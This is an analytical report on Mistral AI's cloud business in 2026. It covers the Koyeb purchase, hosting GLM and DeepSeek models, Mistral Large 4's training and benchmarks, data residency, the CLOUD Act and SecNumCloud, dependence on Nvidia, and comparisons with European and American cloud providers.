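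The table below compares what Koyeb and Mistral promised with what had appeared by December. Mistral's promises are those that SiliconANGLE (2026) and others reported in February. "Partly delivered" means that customers received something similar to what was promised, whether or not it uses Koyeb's technology.

| February promise | Evidence by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Koyeb's platform continues | Improvements after the deal, and sign-up still on the website | Delivered |
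| Koyeb becomes a core part of Mistral Compute | Studio has similar hosting, but no public link to Koyeb | Not documented |
| Better sandboxes | Sandboxes for coding agents and managed agents, with few options | Partly delivered |
| Serverless hosting for MCP servers | Customers can connect a server that already runs elsewhere | Not documented |
| More efficient use of GPUs | No figures from before or after the purchase | Not documented |
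| Better scaling of inference | A priority queue, but no account of a new autoscaler | Not documented |
| Easier use on customers' own hardware | Agents and workflows run there, but apps do not | Partly delivered |

Koyeb's engineers most likely helped build Studio's hosting, perhaps without reusing much of their old code. If so, the purchase could have been worthwhile for Mistral even though Koyeb's customers saw little of the result. Mistral had still not announced a service that let customers rent GPUs by the second and suspend them between requests.

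### Chinese models on Mistral's machines

In August Mistral decided to host other developers' open models as well as its own, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Nvidia had mentioned such a plan when Mistral announced its cloud in June 2025. Mistral explained that companies now combine several models for different kinds of work and should be able to run all of them under the same regional controls and service commitments.

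*Mistral to host external models, GLM first* (Kitson, 2026) gives the example of a customer who uses Mistral's models for general tasks and GLM for complex programming. That customer no longer needs a second cloud provider, a second API or another round of legal checks. Amazon and Microsoft already offered a similar choice of models, so Mistral was catching up.

Kitson correctly expected the next models to be Chinese too. By late November, Mistral AI also listed Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and GLM 5.3 Flash, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Because Mistral runs downloaded copies of the models, Z.ai and DeepSeek don't receive customers' questions. Customers still depend on the Chinese developers for how the models behave and for new versions.

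Selling GLM makes sense for a company that needs customers for its GPUs, because those who prefer GLM would otherwise use another cloud. Mistral charges $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM 5.3, compared with $7.50 for its own Medium 3.5. But a model developer would be unlikely to sell a cheaper competitor if its own models were good enough for every customer. In August Mistral probably had no open model that could match GLM at programming, and it needed one quickly.

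### Mistral Large 4 and the cost of research

Kitson saw hosting outside models as another sign that Mistral was changing from a model maker into an infrastructure supplier. People who valued Mistral for its open models had reason to worry, because engineers and money committed to data centres aren't available for research. The usual defence is that income from infrastructure pays for research. Mistral Large 4, released as a preview on 6 October, is the best test of that defence so far.

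Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Large 4* describes a model with 1 trillion parameters that uses 49 billion of them for each token. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Grace Blackwell GPUs in European data centres that it calls its own, though it rents the space. It had trained Large 3 on 3,000 older H200 GPUs. If each new GPU is 2.5 times as fast, as CoreWeave's figure suggests, the new cluster was about three times as powerful.

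The 3,800 GPUs used to train Large 4 fill 53 racks, and Mistral's first cluster probably had about 58 racks of GB200s, so Mistral could have trained the model there with little capacity to spare. If it had had 18,000 GB200s in service since February, it would have used only about a fifth of them for its most important model. That is possible, since Mistral also had customers to serve, but a cluster of about 58 racks now looks even more likely.

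Mistral published the model's weights on 29 October, according to Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026). In the three weeks since the preview, it had continued to train the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 28% to 41%. Having its own GPUs probably made the extra training easier to arrange, although a rented cluster would have worked too.

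In the scores below, from Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight*, Mistral's model scored about as well as the best Chinese open models the company chose for comparison. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a project's maintainers would accept the code a model writes, and the Cyber Index tests how well a model finds and repairs security flaws.

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Cyber Index |
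|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 19.7% | 41% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 31% | 57% |
| GLM-5.3 | 17.8% | 40% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.3% | 21% | 41% |

In its summary, Mistral claims the lead in both coding and defensive security. The coding claim is fair, if narrow, but the security claim is not, because DeepSeek's model and MiMo-V2.6-Pro (56%) both scored higher. Closed models were still well ahead. In blind comparisons of programming answers, graders preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78% of cases.

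Large 4's efficiency was more impressive. It tied with GLM-5.3 on a broader coding index while using 47% fewer tokens per task. If each token takes about the same compute on either model, the same GPUs can complete almost twice as many tasks with Large 4. Better scheduling is unlikely to bring as large a gain, so the research and the cloud may be helping each other equally.

Large 4 is good evidence that the cloud supplies Mistral's researchers with machines, but how much it helps pay for their research is harder to judge. At the costs assumed earlier, Mistral spends about $7 million a month to own and run 3,800 GPUs, and renting them at $4 an hour would cost about $11 million. Owning them would therefore save about $25 million over a six-month training run, which is useful but less than 1% of the €3 billion that Mistral raised from investors in September. Mistral has not published any profit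 from renting out computing, and for now investors are almost certainly paying for most of the research.

Mistral has remained at least as open while building data centres. After restricting Large 2 and keeping Medium 3 closed, it released the weights of Medium 3.5, Large 3 and Large 4. A company with a cloud can better afford to release weights, because it can earn money from running models it gives away.

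Large 4 is also too big for most customers to run themselves. Even at one byte per parameter, its weights need about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, more than three GB300s provide at 288 gigabytes each. At the loading speed assumed earlier, waking a sleeping copy would take more than eight minutes. Most companies that want to use Large 4 will therefore have to pay to use a copy that is always running, either from Mistral or from another cloud provider that has downloaded it.

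## How far the cloud is a European alternative to the US providers

A company may rent Mistral Large 4 from Mistral instead of an American cloud for any of four reasons: to keep its data in Europe, to keep that data out of reach of foreign courts, to have a European operator, or to use technology that nobody outside Europe can cut off. Sellers use "sovereign" for all four, but a service can provide one without the others. An Amazon data centre in Frankfurt, for example, keeps data in Europe under an American operator. Koyeb, a French company, ran applications in Washington.

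Mistral has a good claim to be a European operator, but its promises about location have exceptions, its protection from foreign law depends on which machines it uses, and all its chips come from an American company.

### Where the data go

The bank with the chatbot gets a promise about location only if it pays extra for the EU endpoint. Even then, Mistral AI (2026) allows for "limited, safeguarded transfers to sub-processors" outside the region. A sub-processor is another company that handles personal data on Mistral's behalf, such as a cloud host. Mistral doesn't define "limited" in the announcement and refers customers to its Trust Center for details. ServerNews' *Концепция европейского ИИ-суверенитета Mistral AI включает создание 1 ГВт мощностей* (2026) notes that these transfers could matter to hospitals, defence organisations and public bodies.

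Account and billing records may also leave the region. They would show when and how much the bank uses the service, though not normally what its customers asked.

The bank can also lose the regional guarantee by accident, because the endpoint supports only one tool, function calling, in which the model outputs a call for the bank's own program to run. If a developer builds a service that needs another tool, Mistral AI no longer guarantees regional processing for that workload. Using the endpoint also doesn't determine how long Mistral keeps the question, so the bank has to arrange zero data retention separately.

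The standard contract gives customers little say over which suppliers process their data. Under Mistral AI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026), customers agree in advance that Mistral may appoint sub-processors. They have ten days to object to a new one, and only on data-protection grounds. If the two sides can't agree, Mistral may end the contract or the affected service.

Customers have a right to object to new suppliers but not to new locations for existing ones. Schneider noticed in 2025 that when Mistral added the United States to Google's processing locations, it also stopped promising to tell customers about every change to its supplier list.

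Many software companies use similar terms, and a large customer can negotiate better ones. A bank would probably have to, because the EU's rules on banks' technology suppliers require much wider inspection rights for critical services than Mistral offers. Mistral allows one on-site audit a year, at the customer's expense and with 90 days' notice.

### What the CLOUD Act does

The CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in March 2018, requires cloud and communications providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. The law grew out of a dispute with Microsoft. In 2013, prosecutors in a drug case served the company with a warrant for emails it kept in Dublin, and Microsoft argued that an American warrant had no force there. The case was before the Supreme Court when Congress settled the matter by passing the act.

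American authorities still need a warrant or another legal order, usually for particular accounts, so the law doesn't give them unrestricted access to a European data centre. A provider can challenge an order, but the special procedure for conflicts with foreign law applies only to countries that have signed an agreement with the United States, such as Britain and Australia. For other countries, the provider has to rely on judges' general willingness to weigh another country's interests.

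The reach of this law depends on who controls the data. Amazon can't avoid an order by using a German data centre, and a German subsidiary may not shield the data if the parent company can obtain it. A European company can also come under US jurisdiction if it does enough business in the US.

### Who could receive an order

If Mistral holds the data on its own machines in France, American prosecutors would have to go to Mistral or ask the French authorities for help. Because Mistral sells in the United States and offers an endpoint there, an American court might decide it has jurisdiction over the company. Enforcing an order for data in France would still be much harder than enforcing one against Amazon. A 1968 French law also restricts what companies may give foreign authorities outside treaty channels.

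If an American supplier holds readable data for Mistral, prosecutors can seek it directly from that supplier. Europe Alternatives' *Mistral AI*, a directory entry and a fairly weak source, lists Google Cloud as the main host for Mistral's inference. That may describe the period before Mistral had its own GPUs. But the EU endpoint uses data centres in EU and EFTA countries, and Mistral has announced no site of its own in an EFTA country, so it probably still rents some of those machines. Mistral AI describes the GPUs as infrastructure it manages, which could include rented ones.

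Because Microsoft has ordered capacity from Mistral, two banks could use Medium 3.5 on neighbouring GPUs in the same French data centre, one through Mistral and the other through Azure. Microsoft could receive a US order to hand over the second bank's data because it controls that data as the bank's cloud provider, even though Mistral owns the GPU.

Where the bank runs its own software also matters. If its chatbot runs on Amazon's cloud and sends questions to Mistral's model, Amazon may hold copies of the questions in the chatbot's logs. Moving the model to France then does little to keep the conversations out of an American court.

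A bank that runs Mistral's model on its own disconnected machines avoids most of these problems, because no cloud provider has the data.

### SecNumCloud

France has an official test for legal protection called SecNumCloud. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, qualifies individual cloud services after an outside assessor has examined them. The current rules date from March 2022 and cover security and exposure to foreign law. The provider must have its headquarters in the EU and keep customers' data there. Shareholders from outside the EU may hold no more than 24% each and 39% together, and non-EU suppliers must be unable to access the data.

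SecNumCloud qualification ensures that the operator is not subject to laws that apply outside the country that passed them, according to a government reply published by the Assemblée nationale. The requirement gained force in April 2026 with France's Decree 2026-272, which LSTI describes in *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards*. Compare the Cloud's *OVHcloud Earns France's Top Security Certification for Its Public Cloud Platform* explains that sensitive state data in a commercial cloud must now be hosted on a qualified service.

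Mistral Compute does not appear to be qualified, and Mistral doesn't seem to have applied. Mistral AI lists security features on its cloud page, but no certification. Europe Alternatives says the company meets two common security standards, ISO 27001 and SOC 2. These are useful to a bank's security department, but they don't cover whether a foreign court can demand data.

The only publicly known application involving Mistral is for a service run by Numspot, a French cloud company. *Mistral et Numspot s'allient pour une intelligence artificielle* (Boero, 2026) reported in September that the two partners had begun the process. Numspot supplies the GPUs, storage, orchestration, updates and security, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral AI s'allie à NumSpot pour proposer une IA hébergée en France*. ANSSI had just qualified Numspot's basic infrastructure, but the new AI service on top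 of it needed its own approval.

Dassault Systèmes' Outscale already offered Mistral Medium on its qualified SecNumCloud service, according to Deun's *OUTSCALE enriches its offering with Mistral Embed & Mistral Medium on SecNumCloud*. When the French state decided to test Mistral's proprietary models in its digital products until June 2026, it used dedicated machines at Outscale, according to an agreement published by the Ministère de l'Économie (2025). Mistral Compute had no outside customers at the time, but it had gained its first six months before the arrangement with Numspot. So Mistral still relies on other companies' machines for its most sensitive French customers.

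Ownership may be part of the reason. American venture funds led Mistral's first three funding rounds, and Samsung and several American investors bought shares in September 2026. Mistral doesn't seem to have published a full list of shareholders, so it is unclear whether non-EU shareholders hold more than 39%. If Numspot is the provider, the limits apply to its shareholders instead.

*Non, la "souveraineté" vendue par Microsoft et Mistral n'est pas reconnue* (Belfiore, 2026) objects to the word "sovereign" in the Microsoft agreement because the offer did not meet the French definition. Belfiore is right that the offer would not qualify for sensitive state data. But French law doesn't stop companies from using the word in advertisements, so a buyer who needs legal protection should ask for the certificate.

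### What EU law adds

Under the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, a foreign court order does not by itself justify sending personal data abroad. The Data Act requires cloud companies to take measures against unlawful foreign access to non-personal data. An American provider can therefore receive a US order that EU law forbids it to obey, and its customers can't know in advance which law it will break.

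The Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Commission proposed on 3 June 2026, would give public bodies more direct criteria for judging whether a cloud service is sufficiently protected from foreign control, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026). Wired-Gov's *Europe's Technology Sovereignty Package* describes four levels of "Union assurance", based on operating independence, control, resilience and exposure to foreign jurisdictions. A graded scale makes sense because a city's tourism chatbot needs less protection than its police records.

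The Commission also wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. EU-based providers had about 29% of the European cloud market in 2017 and have lost share since, according to the Commission figures in Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). The Commission's plans are not yet binding. According to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, the Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree to the proposal. They may change the levels.

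Mensch doubts that rules will help European companies. In sworn testimony recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), he argued that regulation favours large companies, which can afford the extra costs and the lobbyists. He wanted governments to buy more from European suppliers instead. There is some support for his view in SecNumCloud, because a large American company found a French partner and met the French requirements first. S3NS, the Thales subsidiary that uses Google's technology, announced its qualification in December 2025, before Mistral Compute had any outside customers.

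### Foreign landlords and shareholders

Mistral is headquartered in Paris and runs its own GPUs, which makes it a European operator in the ordinary sense. Of its landlords, Eclairion is French and EcoDataCenter is Swedish, but Digital Realty, which owns the site at Les Ulis, is American.

An American landlord is a smaller legal risk than an American cloud provider. Digital Realty supplies a building, power and cooling and would not normally have the passwords to Mistral's servers, so it has little data to hand over. But US sanctions on Mistral or one of its customers might force Digital Realty to stop dealing with them, which could disrupt the service because Mistral can't move 10 MW of equipment quickly.

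The same is broadly true of American investors such as Microsoft and Nvidia. A minority shareholder can't normally demand a customer's files, but it may influence whom Mistral buys from or sells to. Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral needs foreign money because France has no pension funds that can make such large investments. He defended Abu Dhabi's part in Campus IA by saying that the project's governance was sound and that Bpifrance had a seat on the board.

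### Who could stop the supply

Mistral is weakest in supply, because every GPU it has announced comes from Nvidia. Mensch promised a "completely independent" offering in 2025, but in May 2026 he said under oath that Europe obviously could not compete in AI without depending on non-European companies.

Nvidia designs its GPUs in California and has most of them made in Taiwan, but American export rules cover them all because their design and manufacture rely on American technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world. France and Sweden were among 18 favoured allies, but Poland and Portugal were not. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, so Mistral never lost access. Still, the rule showed that an American government could treat some EU members worse than others,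 and that a European cloud could do little about it.

If exports stopped tomorrow, the GPUs in Essonne would keep working. Mistral would lose its supply of replacements and probably Nvidia's technical support and software updates. Suppose 5% of its 13,800 GB300s failed each year and it could replace none of them. After three years it would have

13,800 × 0.95³ = about 11,800 GPUs.

The bank's chatbot would keep running, but Mistral could not build its gigawatt of data centre capacity, and its prices would become less competitive each year with those of clouds that have newer chips.

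A customer of an American cloud could lose its service much faster, because the provider can close an account in minutes. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after American sanctions. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. Few companies are likely to face sanctions, but those that might would benefit from having years to find another supplier.

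### The case for partial control

La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026) argues that a country doesn't have to make every transistor to be sovereign, as long as it keeps enough capacity and alternatives to have a choice. By that standard, a country that buys American chips is less dependent than one that also rents nearly all its computing from American clouds. The argument is persuasive, especially because no European company yet sells a chip that could replace Nvidia's for training large models. AMD, the most obvious other supplier, is also American.

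Mensch made a similar argument about bargaining power. He told the Assemblée nationale that Europe would have something to withhold in a dispute if it made and exported some digital services rather than importing them all. ASML is an example of this kind of leverage, because Nvidia's manufacturer can't make its most advanced chips without ASML's machines. But those machines also contain American parts, and the US government has used that to influence where ASML can sell them.

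By Mensch's account, a gigawatt of capacity that costs $50 billion can bring in about $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. Huang has put Nvidia's share of the cost at around $35 billion, so on these figures Nvidia would receive about a third of what customers pay over those five years. The rest would pay for European staff, buildings, electricity and research, apart from whatever went to foreign lenders and shareholders. If Europe supplied only the electricity, Mensch estimates it would keep about 10% of the value. The $20 billion is optimistic for Mistral, which has yet to reach $1 billion in annual revenue, but even half that amount would leave more money in Europe than selling only electricity would.

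### How much smaller Mistral is

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026 and Microsoft about $170 billion, Fortune reported in October. Mistral's €3 billion funding round and $830 million loan total about $4.3 billion, as much as Amazon spends in seven days and Microsoft in nine. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, and both companies invest worldwide, so the gap within European AI is smaller. But Mistral's money also has to pay for research and last longer than a year.

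Mistral's announced sites come to about 77 MW. La Clé Publique reports that Mistral has also reserved 96 MW at Campus IA, to open in early 2028 and grow to as much as 200 MW. The initial 96 MW would bring Mistral's total to 173 MW. At Mensch's price of $50 million per megawatt, Microsoft's spending for 2026 alone would pay for 3,400 MW, and about 15 weeks of that spending would cover Mistral's whole plan for 2030.

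Most customers need far less capacity than that. The drug company in the previous section could train its model on one rack in 56 hours, whether the provider owns 200 racks or 20,000. The provider's size matters more if the company suddenly needs 5,000 GPUs or wants a spare copy of its service in another country. Size also affects prices, because a large provider can bargain harder with suppliers.

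### What else a customer has to buy

Besides a model, the bank's chatbot needs a way to check who the customer is, look up her card in a database, store the conversation and keep backups. AWS, Azure and Google Cloud sell managed services for all of this. Mistral lists no managed database on its cloud page. According to Mensch's testimony, it does charge for storage and ordinary processor time, so the bank could install a database itself, but its engineers would have to maintain it.

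Mensch told the inquiry that a small company should start with profitable AI services and add the low-margin ones later, largely from open-source software. This order may be right for Mistral's finances, but it doesn't help a customer who wants to leave Azure now. Running a database that thousands of companies trust with their accounts also takes years of experience, even if the software is free. Koyeb's engineers have some of that experience, but there were only 16 of them.

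### European rivals and American "sovereign" clouds

The French companies OVHcloud and Scaleway are better replacements for a general US cloud than Mistral, because they sell databases, storage and virtual machines as well as GPUs. OVHcloud's public cloud platform also has SecNumCloud qualification, according to LeMagIT's *SecNumCloud : le cloud public d'OVHcloud et l'IaaS de Numspot obtiennent la qualification* (2026). Mistral has its own models and far more of the newest GPUs than Scaleway had in 2025, but OVHcloud and Scaleway can also download and run Mistral's Large 4.

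Nebius and Nscale compete more directly for large GPU orders, and both have sold capacity to Microsoft. Nebius is based in Amsterdam and listed in New York, while Nscale is British and outside the EU. A customer who only wants many GPUs in Europe has good reason to get quotes from Mistral, Nebius and Nscale.

The American providers have responded with "sovereign" services. AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026, with separate systems and staff in the EU. Microsoft offers European controls on Azure and can run its software on a customer's disconnected machines. These services solve the location problem about as well as Mistral's cloud does and offer many more products. But Amazon and Microsoft are still American companies, and ServerNews notes that Microsoft has admitted it could not guarantee sovereignty if American authorities demanded data.

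S3NS solves the legal problem differently, by putting Thales in charge of Google's technology. ANSSI granted the service a three-year qualification. S3NS has stronger official protection against foreign orders than Mistral Compute, but it depends on American software as well as American chips.

| Service | Data stay in Europe | Protection from American orders | Operator | If American supplies stopped |
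|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's EU endpoint | Questions and answers, with exceptions | Fairly good on Mistral's own machines, but no certificate | French | Its own GPUs keep running |
| Mistral's models on Azure | If the customer chooses a European region | Weak | American | Microsoft might have to end the service |
| Mistral's models on Outscale's qualified cloud | Yes | SecNumCloud | French | Existing machines keep running |
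| S3NS | Yes | SecNumCloud | French | No new software from Google |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Yes | Disputed, because Amazon owns it | German subsidiary of an American company | Could run separately for a time |
| Mistral's models on a customer's own machines | If the machines are there | Good for a European customer | The customer | Existing machines keep running |

### Which buyers can switch

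Mistral's cloud can replace an American one for a company that mainly needs a model or a GPU cluster. A German software firm that uses an American model to summarise contracts could send the same text to Large 4 on the EU endpoint, if its summaries are good enough. The firm would get a European operator and could still move the model elsewhere. A research company that rents GPUs from an American neocloud could also switch, if Mistral has machines available and will accept a contract of the right length.

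For most large companies, Mistral is a supplement to the US providers. A bank with years of software on AWS won't leave just because a French company offers a good chatbot model. It may still give Mistral some of its AI work, so that it has a second supplier if prices rise or relations with Washington get worse. To benefit legally, it also has to keep the chatbot conversations off the American cloud services it uses, which takes more work than redirecting its requests to Mistral.

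Mistral's cloud is no help to a retailer that wants to move everything off Azure, and OVHcloud or Scaleway would be a better place to start. It also can't replace an American provider for a company that needs the strongest closed models, since Mistral doesn't sell them. A French ministry with sensitive data can't use Mistral Compute without the certificate, but it can use Mistral's models on Outscale's machines, and probably on Numspot's once ANSSI approves Numspot's service.
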